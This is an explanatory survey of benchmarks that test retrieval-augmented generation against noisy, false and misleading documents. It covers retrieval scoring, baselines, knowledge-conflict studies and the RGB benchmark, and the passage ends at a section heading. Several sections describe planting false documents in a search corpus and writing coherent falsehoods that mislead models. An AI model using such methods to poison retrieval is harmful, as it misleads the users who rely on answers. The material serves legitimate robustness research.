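# Measuring how retrieval-augmented generation copes with noisy and misleading documents

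## How retrieval-augmented generation works and how retrieved documents go wrong

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word or word-piece after another. A search step first fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model then answers with those documents as part of its input. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method under this name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Chatbots that search the web and many company help desks work this way.

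The search step is there because a model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can answer from training alone, stops at the date of its training data and has gaps before that date, which the model may fill with inventions. Retrieved documents can supply the missing information, but they can also be irrelevant, outdated or false, and a model that would have answered correctly without them may then answer wrongly. Researchers have built many tests to measure how often this happens. The tests differ in what they change and what they hold fixed, and these differences are hard to follow without some idea of how retrieval-augmented generation works.

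### From question to answer

Gao, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, divide the simplest kind of RAG into indexing, retrieval and generation.

Indexing happens ahead of time. Software converts web pages, PDFs and other files to plain text and splits the text into chunks, because a model can take in only a limited amount at once. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues split six million Wikipedia articles at their paragraph breaks into 20 million chunks and counted each chunk as a "document". An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

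When a question comes in, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The system compares this vector with the vector of every chunk and keeps the k chunks that come closest. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the step as

$$R(q,\mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q),E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

where q is the question, 𝒟 the collection of N documents (the corpus), E the embedding model, and σ a measure of similarity, such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. There are variants. Some systems have one encoder for questions and another for documents, as in the formula that *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) gives; others score documents by the words they share with the question, usually with a formula called BM25. Many add a reranker, a slower model that takes the question and a shortlisted document together and reorders the shortlist.

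Generation is the last step:

$$y = F(q, R(q,\mathcal{D}), P)$$

Here R is the retriever, F is the language model that generates the answer y, and P is an instruction. The question, documents and instruction all go into one prompt. The instruction matters because it can allow the model to draw on its parametric knowledge or, as Gao and colleagues note, confine it to the documents.

In the 2020 system, the retriever gave each passage z a probability p(z|x) for the input x, and the generator gave each answer y a probability p(y|x,z). The system combined the answer probabilities across the retrieved passages, weighting each by p(z|x), so poorly matched passages counted for less. The prompt-based version normally uses the match scores only to rank the chunks, and the generator receives the text of the k chunks without their scores.

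### Why a similarity score measures topic and not truth

The first formula has no term for whether a passage is true. Developers train retrievers contrastively, moving a question's vector towards passages that answer it and away from passages on other topics. For example, the answer to "Who was awarded the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature?" is Abdulrazak Gurnah. A false sentence that names another novelist as the winner has the same prize, the same year and nearly the same wording as the true one, so there is little reason to expect it to score much lower.

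Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, tested this on twelve retrievers and rerankers and on the language models they were built from. Each item had an opening text and four continuations, one true and three with a single small error. Retrievers chose the continuation most similar to the opening, while language models chose the one they gave the highest probability. The language models were typically right 60–70% of the time and the retrievers often only 25–35%, where guessing would give 25%. Because the two kinds of model chose by different rules, the gap does not cleanly measure knowledge lost in retriever training, but the retrievers' low accuracy matters for RAG whatever the cause.

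When Wu and colleagues then gave the best retriever a thousand candidates instead of four, its accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%. A random choice among a thousand would be right only 0.1% of the time, so the retriever must have found the right handful of sentences in most cases and then chosen among them not much better than chance. That is about what one would expect of a retriever that measures topic. Wu and colleagues instead take the drop as a sign that extra candidates confuse it.

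Retrievers can also rank a document highly when it lacks the answer. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) compared two documents for each of 250 questions. One was short and repeated the name of the question's subject but left out the answer; the other contained the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. None of eight retrieval models scored the second document higher in more than 8% of the pairs. This test was deliberately unfair. In a milder one, where both documents opened with a sentence about the subject and only one contained the answer, the better retrievers tended to score that one higher. But when the researchers added a false answer to the short document from the first test, the retrievers ranked it first every time, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did worse with that document than with none.

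### Good and bad documents for one question

The Nobel question comes from RGB, the benchmark of Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Suppose that a search for it turns up these four passages:

| Kind of document | Passage |
|---|---|
| Gold document | On 7 October 2021 the Swedish Academy awarded the Nobel Prize in Literature to the novelist Abdulrazak Gurnah. |
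| Noise document | On 6 October 2022 the Swedish Academy awarded the Nobel Prize in Literature to the French writer Annie Ernaux. |
| Counterfactual document | On 7 October 2021 the Swedish Academy awarded the Nobel Prize in Literature to the novelist Haruki Murakami. |
| Misleading document without a false sentence | Annie Ernaux began October 2021 among the bookmakers' favourites for the Nobel Prize in Literature. The Swedish Academy has since honoured her for the courage and clinical acuity of her writing. |

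A gold document contains the correct answer. A noise document neither contains the answer nor contradicts it. It can be a random page about something else, but an on-topic one, such as a report of another year's prize, is more misleading because it has a name of the right type in the kind of sentence where the answer would appear. A counterfactual document is one that someone wrote or edited to state a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues made theirs by replacing the answer by hand.

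Every sentence in the last passage is true, but the passage omits that Ernaux's prize came a year later, so a hasty reader will conclude that she won in 2021. *JANUS* (2026) collects several terms for such devices from the literature on human communication, including framing, which means selecting and emphasising some aspects of a matter over others, and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. "Misleading document" here means any document that pushes the reader towards a wrong answer, whether by falsehood, framing or omission, and a counterfactual document is the crudest kind.

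In practice the line is not always easy to draw. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGuard, a benchmark that uses Reddit posts about political claims. It labels a post misleading if GPT-4 misjudged the claim when given only that post. The label therefore describes an effect on one model, and a human reader may find the same post harmless. Other passages name a wrong answer without asserting it. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) lists three such types. For the Nobel question, examples might be: "Had the Academy followed the bookmakers, Ernaux would have won in 2021" (hypothetical); "It is a misconception that Murakami won in 2021" (negation); and "Murakami may have won in 2021, though this is unconfirmed" (modal). A model that picks up the nearest plausible name will answer wrongly in all three cases, though a careful reader would not be misled.

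The names for types of documents can be misleading. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) uses "supportive noise" for on-topic text that lacks the answer. In RAGuard, a "supporting" document is one that helps the model reach the correct verdict, and "unrelated" documents are mostly on topic but uninformative.

### Where a test can intervene

A tester can change the question, the corpus, the ranked list or the prompt, and the choice decides which component the score describes.

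If the tester misspells "Nobel" in the question and runs the search again, this tests the retriever directly and the generator indirectly, through the documents retrieved. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) separates the two effects by testing each component alone before testing the whole pipeline. It measures retrievers by Recall@k, the share of the relevant passages that appear among the top k results. In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) compute what they call query robustness by giving the model the misspelt question together with a fixed gold document, so the score measures only the generator.

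Changing the corpus tests both the retriever and the generator. The Murakami page leads to a wrong answer only if the retriever ranks it in the top k and the generator then uses the name from it. A low rate of wrong answers may therefore mean that the generator received the page but didn't use the name, or that the retriever never returned the page, and the final score doesn't show which.

The tester can change the number or order of the documents in the retriever's ranked list. Cao and colleagues supplied between 5 and 100 documents, in the original order, in reverse and after reranking. The documents are realistic because a real search produced them, but comparing different orders or lengths measures the generator's behaviour.

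Finally, the tester can skip the search and write chosen documents straight into the prompt, which tests only the generator. RGB does this with documents collected beforehand, and so does RAGuard in its "oracle retrieval" setting, though RAGuard also has a setting with live search. The tester can control the mixture exactly, for example three noise documents to one gold document, but the method doesn't show how often a real search would produce that mixture. Chen and colleagues also warned their models in the instruction that the documents might contain noise or factual errors, and scores obtained with such a warning may not hold without it.

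Another way to separate the components is to sort questions after the fact, as *IRB* (2026) does, by whether all the gold documents were among the top five results. Correctness was high when they were and dropped sharply otherwise, so the paper concludes that the retriever is the bottleneck. This is plausible, but questions on which the search fails may also be harder, and sorting does not remove that difference, whereas an experiment that swapped the documents for each question would.

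### The no-retrieval baseline

A model that receives the Murakami passage and answers "Haruki Murakami" may have been misled by the passage. But without it, the model might not have known who won, or might have named Murakami anyway. Finding out requires asking the same question without documents. The model's score when it answers this way is the no-retrieval baseline, which papers also call closed-book, zero-context or parametric-only. A wrong answer with documents is evidence of harm only if the model answered the same question correctly without them.

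*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) measures this with the parametric override rate, which is the share of questions a model answers correctly alone but gets wrong when given documents of a particular kind. GPT-4o alone correctly answered 74 of 100 questions about common misconceptions. Of those 74, it got 42 (56.8%) wrong when given three passages that contradicted the correct answer, and 28 (37.8%) wrong when given three "clean" Wikipedia passages. The false content therefore accounts for a net 14 of the 42 errors, and something else accounts for the rest, probably an automatic search that chose passages badly. The study is small and has only one baseline run, so some of the errors may be on questions that the model first answered correctly by luck.

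Cao and colleagues use the baseline in another way. Their no-degradation rate is the share of all trials in which the score with documents is at least as good as the score without. A question that the model gets wrong alone can never count against it here. If every answer scores 0 or 1, the two measures are tied by a simple equation:

$$1 - \text{no-degradation rate} = \text{baseline accuracy} \times \text{override rate}$$

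For GPT-4o with the clean passages, this gives 0.74 × 0.378 = 0.28, or a no-degradation rate of 72%. A 38% loss of previously correct answers and a 72% no-degradation rate therefore describe the same 28 errors per 100 questions. All eleven models that Cao and colleagues tested on ordinary search results, including GPT-5, scored above 75% on this measure. These scores are hard to interpret without the models' baselines because, as Cao and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong would get a perfect score for robustness.

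### Scoring an answer

Most of these tests report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, so they need a way to decide which answers are correct. Exact match compares strings. RGB, for example, counts an answer as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in the output. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but if the reference is "Abdulrazak Gurnah", it rejects "Gurnah" and accepts "Murakami won, not Abdulrazak Gurnah". A second language model can instead compare the answer with the reference. It can handle paraphrases, but it also makes mistakes. For short answers, Cao and colleagues combine the two methods by looking for the string first and, if it is missing, taking the majority vote of three language models. This accepts "Gurnah", but also the Murakami sentence. Researchers call an answer faithful if the documents support it, which is separate from whether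 it is correct.

Whoever builds a test has to decide before scoring whether the model should follow the documents, keep to its own knowledge or report the disagreement when the two conflict, because no scoring method settles this. Under RARE's rule, a model that is right without documents should stay right whatever they contain, and a model that is wrong without them should give the correct answer if the documents hold it and otherwise decline. A tester can apply this rule using the baseline and the reference answer, but the model has neither. If its training data ended before October 2021, it needs a page that names Gurnah, but a page that names Murakami looks no different to it. Yigit-Sert told the models to choose the most reliable information when passages conflicted, while Chen and colleagues told theirs to report factual errors and then give the correct answer. The same reply could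 earn full marks under one instruction and fail under the other.

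## 2017 to mid-2023: tests with distracting and false passages

Researchers were already testing question-answering programs with misleading text before retrieval-augmented generation had its name. Each early program received a question and a paragraph containing the answer, and had to pick out the words that answered the question. This task, called reading comprehension, didn't involve searching for documents. By 2017 the best programs had an F1 score of 84.7 on SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, compared with 91.2 for people. F1 gives partial credit when some words of an answer match the reference.

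### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that programs reached such scores largely by matching words in the question to words in the paragraph. To test this, they added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question but left the correct answer untouched. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their software changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", took a stock fake answer ("Central Park"), and produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowdworkers corrected the grammar separately, and three others threw out any version that was still ungrammatical or contradicted the true answer. The software then tried each surviving sentence on the model under test and kept the one that hurt it most.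 The resulting score is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\,f\big)$$

where p is the paragraph, q the question, a the correct answer, D the set of test items, v the F1 score of model f, and A the procedure that adds the sentence. A depends on f because it chooses the worst sentence for each model.

The average over sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Part of this fall comes from counting only the worst result among up to five altered versions of each paragraph. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, since somebody is likely to slip on at least one version. When Jia and Liang instead added one approved sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2 and the models averaged about 47. In this fairer comparison, people lost 3 points and the models still lost 29.

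The added sentence works like an on-topic noise document. But the true answer always appeared a few lines above it, so the test doesn't measure what a model does when no passage has the answer.

Six years later, in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on large language models. They took 100 school arithmetic word problems and inserted one irrelevant sentence into each. A problem about how many fairground tickets Jeanne must buy might mention that her neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day. By varying the sentence's topic, names and numbers, they made 58,052 problems and used 4,000 of them, about 40 for each original.

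OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to write out its working, solved 95% of the originals and 72.4% of the altered versions. Shi and colleagues also report a "macro accuracy" of 6%, which counts an original problem as solved only if the model gets every version right. This measure depends heavily on the number of versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of the 40 versions would get them all right only 13% of the time.

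Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, so almost any edit would probably have lowered accuracy. But this selection effect can't explain why accuracy was 63.1% with inserted sentences on the problem's own topic and 80.7% with sentences on another topic, so the on-topic sentences were more distracting.

Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised the score from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the majority answer from 20 attempts instead raised it to 88.1%. Some of the distraction was therefore avoidable without a better model. Models were still distracted two years later. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) controlled the distractors more precisely and found that they affected both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic.

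### Swapped answers and the memorization ratio

None of these added sentences contradicted the correct answer. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested what a model does when a passage contradicts something it learned in training. They used software to make such passages in bulk. It picked out questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, then replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same type, drawn at random from the answers in the dataset. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917. Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, a model could answer "Taiwan" from the passage or "Germany" from its training.

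Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and summarised the results in a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer despite the swap, and p_s the share on which it gives the substitute. In one of their experiments the model gave the original answer to 17 questions in 100 and the substitute to 47, so the ratio was 17/(17 + 47), or 27%. The ratio excludes the other 36 answers, which were neither. A model that gave the original answer 8 times, the substitute 22 times and something else 70 times would also score 27%, though it would be far less reliable.

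Another weakness of the ratio is that it lacks a no-retrieval baseline. A correct answer with the original passage does not show that the model knew the answer, because the passage contained it. The ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had appeared in the training data, but only 1.5% on those whose answers had not. As *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, a very low ratio may include questions whose original answer the model never knew.

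The researchers trained versions of T5, Google's text-generating model, to answer from one retrieved passage. Larger versions kept to the original answer more often. On questions from the training set, or with answers that appeared there, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion). The ratio also rose when the training passages were less relevant, presumably because the model learned that passages often didn't help. Adding swapped passages to the training data cut the 27.1% figure to 1.9%.

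That is an improvement only if the model should follow the passage. Longpre and colleagues thought it should, because they had in mind facts that change after training, so they counted "Germany" as a failure. In the RGB benchmark two years later, a model could earn credit for giving this kind of answer instead of following the passage.

### Passages that disagree with one another

A search normally returns more than one passage. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the experiment with Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a T5-based model that can read 100 passages at once. When they swapped the answer in all 100, the memorization ratio was only 3.6%.

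Training seems to explain most of the difference. The top passage contained the answer for about half the questions, while a set of 100 contained it for 89%, so relying on the passages helped more often when a model was trained on 100. Chen, Zhang and Choi also tested a model trained on 100 passages with just one passage. Its ratio was still only 1.5%, so the low ratio did not depend on having many passages at test time.

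Chen, Zhang and Choi then made the passages disagree. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages contained the answer, and they replaced it with a substitute in a random half of those. The model gave the original answer to 52% of the questions and the substitute to 25%. They conclude that the model relies on its parametric knowledge when the passages are evenly split. That is plausible, but the original passages also had the advantage of being unedited. When the competing answers came from an outdated version of Wikipedia or from another reading of an ambiguous question, the model favoured the original answer less.

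The model also relied on very few passages. When the three passages it weighted most heavily kept the original answer and all the others had the substitute, it still gave the original answer 69% of the time. Its confidence did not reflect the disagreement between passages either. Altering a quarter of the answer-bearing passages lowered the probability it assigned to the correct answer on 48% of questions, and altering all of them lowered it on 52%.

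Chen, Zhang and Choi therefore trained a separate program, a calibrator, to decide when the system should decline to answer. A calibrator trained on swapped passages was right 98.6% of the time on other swapped passages, but 13.6% of the time on conflicts that arose from ambiguous questions. The second figure is puzzling, because half the items in that set called for declining, so a program that always declined should score 50%. Still, the gap suggests that the calibrator had learned to detect swaps rather than disagreement in general.

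### Swapped names and coherent falsehoods

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, examined directly whether swapping is a fair test. They asked each model a question without documents and had it write a paragraph supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from scratch supporting a different answer. The researchers discarded a pair if either paragraph failed to support its answer, or if the model changed its answer after reading its own paragraph. In the main test, the model chose between its earlier answer, the rival answer and "uncertain".

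For comparison, they also made swapped paragraphs. When shown these, the models tended to keep their earlier answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Given the line "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", ChatGPT still named Washington D.C. as the capital. The paragraphs written from scratch usually made the models change their answers. When the models saw two of these and no paragraph supporting their earlier answer, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2.

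A weakness of substitution tests is that the altered passage still contains clues to the original answer. A mention of the Washington Monument points to Washington, D.C., even when another name has been substituted. A model that answers "Washington D.C." may be relying on parametric knowledge, but it could just as well be reacting to the clue or to the incoherence of the sentence. Anyone who writes a false page on purpose will leave no such clues, so a model can pass a substitution test and still repeat the claims of a well-written false page. Longpre and colleagues had suggested that models might be partly robust to misinformation because theirs kept to the original answer at least 83% of the time when a name replaced a number, but those passages were the least coherent of all.

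Xie and colleagues changed more than coherence, though. One of ChatGPT's paragraphs said that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, that the government's official website confirms this, and that the royal palace is there. The paragraph repeated the false claim and cited an invented authority, either of which might have swayed a model by itself. Accepting the rival paragraph was also sometimes correct. On its own, ChatGPT had answered 44.4% of the questions in one of the two datasets wrongly, and for some of these the rival answer was true.

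With one paragraph for each side, the ratio was 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues describe a strong "confirmation bias", but a model with no knowledge of its own should score about 50%, so on this comparison only GPT-4 shows that bias. The order of the paragraphs mattered more for some models. For the smallest Llama 2, from Meta, the ratio was 33.3% when the paragraph supporting its own answer came first and 82.8% when the rival paragraph did.

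Xie and colleagues also tested irrelevant passages. Given just one of these, ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72% of the time and its earlier answer 9.8% of the time, although it had answered all of these questions without documents. The small Llama 2 model gave an answer from the irrelevant passage 92.4% of the time.

Researchers still use the question pairs, but the "memory" answers came from models from 2023. *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, a 2026 paper that reuses some of the pairs, first asks every model each question five times without the conflicting passage.

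Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, provide figures for both kinds of false passage on the same questions. They gave GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model) and FiD five retrieved passages per question and falsified some, either by swapping names or by having GPT-4 rewrite the passage. These are the exact-match scores on 256 questions:

| Share of passages falsified | GPT-3.5, swapped names | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 rewrites | FiD, swapped names | FiD, GPT-4 rewrites |
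|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.4 | 50.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 15% | 40.2 | 28.5 | 44.5 | 50.8 |
| 25% | 31.3 | 23.8 | 41.8 | 39.1 |
| 35% | 22.7 | 16.0 | 28.1 | 28.5 |

The rewrites hurt GPT-3.5 more than swapped names did at every level, by 7 to 12 points, though swapped names also did plenty of damage. FiD showed no consistent difference, which fits the earlier finding that it readily takes swapped names from passages. The extra harm from coherent falsehoods therefore seems to depend on the model.

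GPT-3.5 scored 32.0 without retrieval. With swapped names, retrieval brought the score below this baseline at about 25% false passages. With rewrites, the score was already below it at 15%, so a tester who used only swaps would have overestimated how many false passages the system could tolerate. The percentages also understate the contamination. In a sample that Hong and colleagues inspected, fewer than half of the passages could be falsified at all, so if that sample is typical, a rate of 35% means falsifying about three-quarters of the passages that could be falsified.

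They found that the new name didn't fit the surrounding text in 27.5% of the swapped passages. In one, Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret, but his wife was still called Gaye Raymond.

Hong and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust. They trained FiD to label each passage as genuine or falsified while it learned to answer questions, then put its labels into GPT-3.5's prompt. With a quarter of the passages rewritten, 97% of those FiD flagged were false, but it missed more than a third of the false ones. The labels raised GPT-3.5's score at the 35% level from 16.0 to 21.5, still well below its score with no documents. A labeller needed training on both swaps and rewrites to cope with both.

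GPT-3.5 was much worse at finding the false passages itself. Of the passages it flagged, 26% were false, hardly better than the 25% expected from picking at random. Telling it to look for false passages still raised its score from 28.5 to 36.3 at the 15% level, perhaps because the instruction made it rely more on its parametric knowledge.

### False documents in the corpus

In these experiments, the researchers altered passages after the search, so they did not test whether the retriever would select a false document. In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead added false documents to the corpus before the search. GPT-3.5 wrote one for each of 1,500 questions, and the researchers added them to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They did the same with 1,534 questions about COVID-19 and a collection of news articles.

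GPT-3.5 wrote the documents in several ways, such as composing an article in support of a chosen false answer or restating that answer in ten different wordings. When FiD was paired with a retriever that compares vectors, the articles lowered exact match on the Wikipedia questions from 49.7 to 42.3, and the restatements lowered it to 30.5. With BM25 as the retriever, the restatements lowered it from 41.2 to 14.6, probably because they repeated so many words from the question. The largest relative fall across all the combinations was 87%.

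Even when GPT-3.5 was simply asked for a background document on each question, with no intent to deceive, its mistakes lowered the score from 49.7 to 47.4.

The false passages made up about 0.1% of the news collection and at most 0.02% of the Wikipedia one. These small shares are less alarming than they look because the passages answered the exact questions in the test, while a real attacker would have to guess, at least roughly, what people will ask. The drops in exact match also don't show how often the system gave the planted answer, which later studies of planted text count separately.

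### What was missing by mid-2023

By mid-2023, ChatGPT plugins and the new Bing were answering questions from live web pages, but none of these experiments showed how well chat models could do this. Longpre and colleagues and Chen, Zhang and Choi had used models trained for question answering, while the prompted model in the Pan and Hong experiments was text-davinci-003, which read passages from Wikipedia or news archives. Xie and colleagues tested chat models, but mostly on paragraphs that a model had been prompted to write, and with the possible answers listed. The scores could not be compared either, because an F1 score on SQuAD and a memorization ratio measure different things on different questions. There was no common test that gave several chat models the same questions with passages from an ordinary web search, and scored whether they could ignore noise, decline to answer when the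 answer was absent, and notice a false statement. The RGB benchmark was an attempt to provide one.

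## September 2023: the RGB benchmark of Chen et al.

Chen and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, posted RGB (short for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark) in September 2023 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2024. They tested four abilities that they considered necessary for RAG. Noise robustness means finding the answer even when some documents lack it. Negative rejection means declining to answer when no document contains the answer. Information integration means combining facts from several documents. Counterfactual robustness means noticing a false statement in the documents and still answering correctly. Gao and colleagues later adopted the same four abilities in their survey of RAG.

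### From news articles to test questions

Measuring how well a model uses documents requires questions that it can't answer without them, so Chen and colleagues started from recent news articles. They had ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) pick out the event in each article, write a question about it and supply the answer. One article led to the question "Who was awarded the 2022 Nobel Prize for Physiology and Medicine?", with "Svante Pääbo" and "Svante Paabo" as accepted answers. The researchers then checked the answers by hand and dropped questions whose answers were hard to find with a search engine, so RGB leaves out many of the cases where a real search would fail.

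For each remaining question, the researchers fetched ten web pages through Google and cut the text into chunks of up to 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). An embedding model selected the 30 chunks that best matched the question. These chunks and the snippets from Google's results were the documents for that question. The researchers sorted them into gold documents, which contained the answer, and noise documents, which did not. The noise documents are on topic because they also came from a search for the question.

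RGB has 600 of these base questions, which test both noise robustness and negative rejection. Another 200 questions test information integration, and 200 more test counterfactual robustness. Half of each set is in English and half in Chinese, so the English scores are based on 300, 100 and 100 questions respectively.

The sorting contained mistakes. In March 2024 the researchers added "refined" files for the base questions to the benchmark's code repository, *An implementation for Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They had removed wrongly sorted documents, added some gold documents and corrected some answers. The repository does not give the number of changes, and the results in the 2023 paper predate them.

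For every ability tested, the models received five documents per question and the same instruction. It warned that the documents might contain noise or factual errors. It told the model to answer if the documents contained the answer, and otherwise to output a fixed sentence saying it could not answer because of insufficient information. If the documents contradicted the facts, the model was to write "There are factual errors in the provided documents" and then give the correct answer. By contrast, the benchmark *RAGStress* (2026) uses a neutral prompt, with no instruction to distrust the documents or flag inconsistencies, so its scores reflect the models' default behaviour.

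Chen and colleagues tested ChatGPT and five open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, all of them from 2023. These are the English results in per cent for the three abilities on which they report all six models:

| Model | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, 4 of 5 documents noise | Refusals, exact wording | Refusals, graded by ChatGPT | Integration, no noise | Integration, 2 of 5 documents noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
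| ChatGPT | 96.33 | 76.00 | 24.67 | 45.00 | 55 | 34 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 93.67 | 70.67 | 9.00 | 25.00 | 45 | 35 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 91.33 | 57.33 | 10.33 | 41.33 | 34 | 21 |
| Vicuna-7B | 87.67 | 60.33 | 17.00 | 33.33 | 60 | 43 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.33 | 73.67 | 31.00 | 35.67 | 55 | 37 |
| BELLE-7B | 83.33 | 64.67 | 5.67 | 32.33 | 40 | 24 |

### Noise robustness

With five documents, a noise ratio of 0.8 means four noise documents and one gold document. As the ratio rose from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.2, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 96.33% to 94.67%, 94.00%, 90.00% and 76.00%. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can handle some noise but that a high share of it harms their performance.

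That conclusion is only partly secure, because each step replaced a gold document with a noise document, so the number of documents with the answer fell from five to one as the noise increased. About two-thirds of ChatGPT's total loss came in the last step, from two gold documents to one. A model with two gold documents can still answer correctly if it overlooks one, or if one was wrongly classed as gold and lacks the answer, but with only one, either problem can prevent a correct answer. Keeping a single gold document throughout while adding noise would have separated the two effects.

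Accuracy also counts a refusal as an error. ChatGPT failed on 72 of the 300 questions at the highest noise ratio. The instruction allowed it to decline, so some of these failures may have been refusals, which a user would much prefer to a wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues looked through the wrong answers and found three common causes, which they illustrate with answers by ChatGLM2-6B:

- **Long distance between question and answer in the document.** The model had to say whom Iga Swiatek beat to win the 2022 Qatar Open. The gold document named the tournament once at the beginning and the opponent, Anett Kontaveit, much later. The model answered Ons Jabeur, whom Swiatek had beaten at the US Open according to a noise document.
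- **Uncertain evidence.** Articles from before the launch of Apple's headset predicted that its name would be "Reality Pro". The model repeated this although a gold document gave the real name, Vision Pro.
- **Confusion of similar concepts.** For Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, the model gave the revenue from cars alone ($16.86 billion) instead of the total ($18.76 billion).

The Tesla question also shows a weakness of RGB's string matching. A model that listed both figures without choosing between them would have been marked correct, so the method favours models that write long replies.

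### Negative rejection

When all five documents were noise, ChatGPT wrote the required refusal sentence for 24.67% of the English questions. Qwen-7B-Chat did so for 31%, the highest rate of the six models. Because models often refused in different words, Chen and colleagues also had ChatGPT judge whether each reply was a refusal. By this count, ChatGPT had the highest rate, 45%.

The choice of method mattered even more in Chinese, where ChatGPT's rate was 5.33% by exact wording and 43.33% by grading. The exact-wording count seems to measure mainly whether a model can reproduce a sentence, but as Chen and colleagues point out, it is still relevant for developers whose software has to recognise refusals automatically. The graded count is closer to what a reader would call declining, but ChatGPT graded its own replies as well as those of its competitors.

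Even by the graded count, ChatGPT answered more than half of the questions whose answers were missing from its documents. Chen and colleagues give two examples of such mistakes from ChatGLM2-6B. When asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, it answered Germany, based on a document about the 2018 Games. When asked who would direct the film *Irredeemable*, it answered Adam McKay, while the reference answer is Jeymes Samuel. Chen and colleagues attribute the second mistake to uncertain evidence, because the document did not state outright that McKay would direct. But the document did report that the studio had attached the "writer-director" McKay to the film, and many people would draw the same conclusion from that. The document was probably out of date, and the model could not have detected this.

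A model that declined every question would score 100% on negative rejection and 0% on noise robustness, so neither score means much without the other. The rejection rate also counts only refusals, so a model that ignores the useless documents and answers correctly from its parametric knowledge fails the item. This hardly mattered in 2023, because the models had not seen the news in question, but it became important in later runs.

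### Information integration

For this test, Chen and colleagues extended the questions so that each needed two or more facts from different documents, for example "Who won the MVPs of Super Bowl 2022 and 2023?" (MVP means most valuable player). Vicuna-7B had the best score without noise, 60%, but fell to 43% when two of the five documents were noise. ChatGPT fell from 55% to 34%. Vicuna's five-point lead without noise could easily be due to chance, because the test had only 100 questions.

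Combining facts seems to be difficult in itself, beyond the drop in scores expected when a model has to get two facts right instead of one. With a single gold document among five, ChatGPT answered 76% of the simple questions correctly. As a rough estimate, if it found each half of a double question independently at that rate, it would get both right 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76). This estimate is pessimistic for the test without noise, in which all five documents were useful, yet ChatGPT scored only 55%. With two noise documents it scored 34%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the documents for one half of the question act as noise for the other half. The scoring may also contribute, since both answers have to match their reference strings.

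Chen et al. sorted the mistakes that ChatGLM2-6B made without noise. Of these, 38% were of the kinds already found in the noise test. In another 28%, the model merged the two halves of the question, for example by putting both France and Germany in Group D of the 2022 World Cup, although Germany was in Group E. In a further 28%, it answered only one half, for example by naming Cooper Kupp as the Super Bowl MVP of 2022 and leaving out 2023. The remaining 6% were misalignments, in which the model attached a fact to the wrong half, such as naming *CODA*, the Best Picture of 2022, as the winner for 2023.

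Chen and colleagues suggested having the model break the question into steps, but thought this would make answers too slow. Models that write out their reasoning before answering have since become common, and results from a later benchmark, PRGB, suggest that doing so helps.

### Counterfactual robustness

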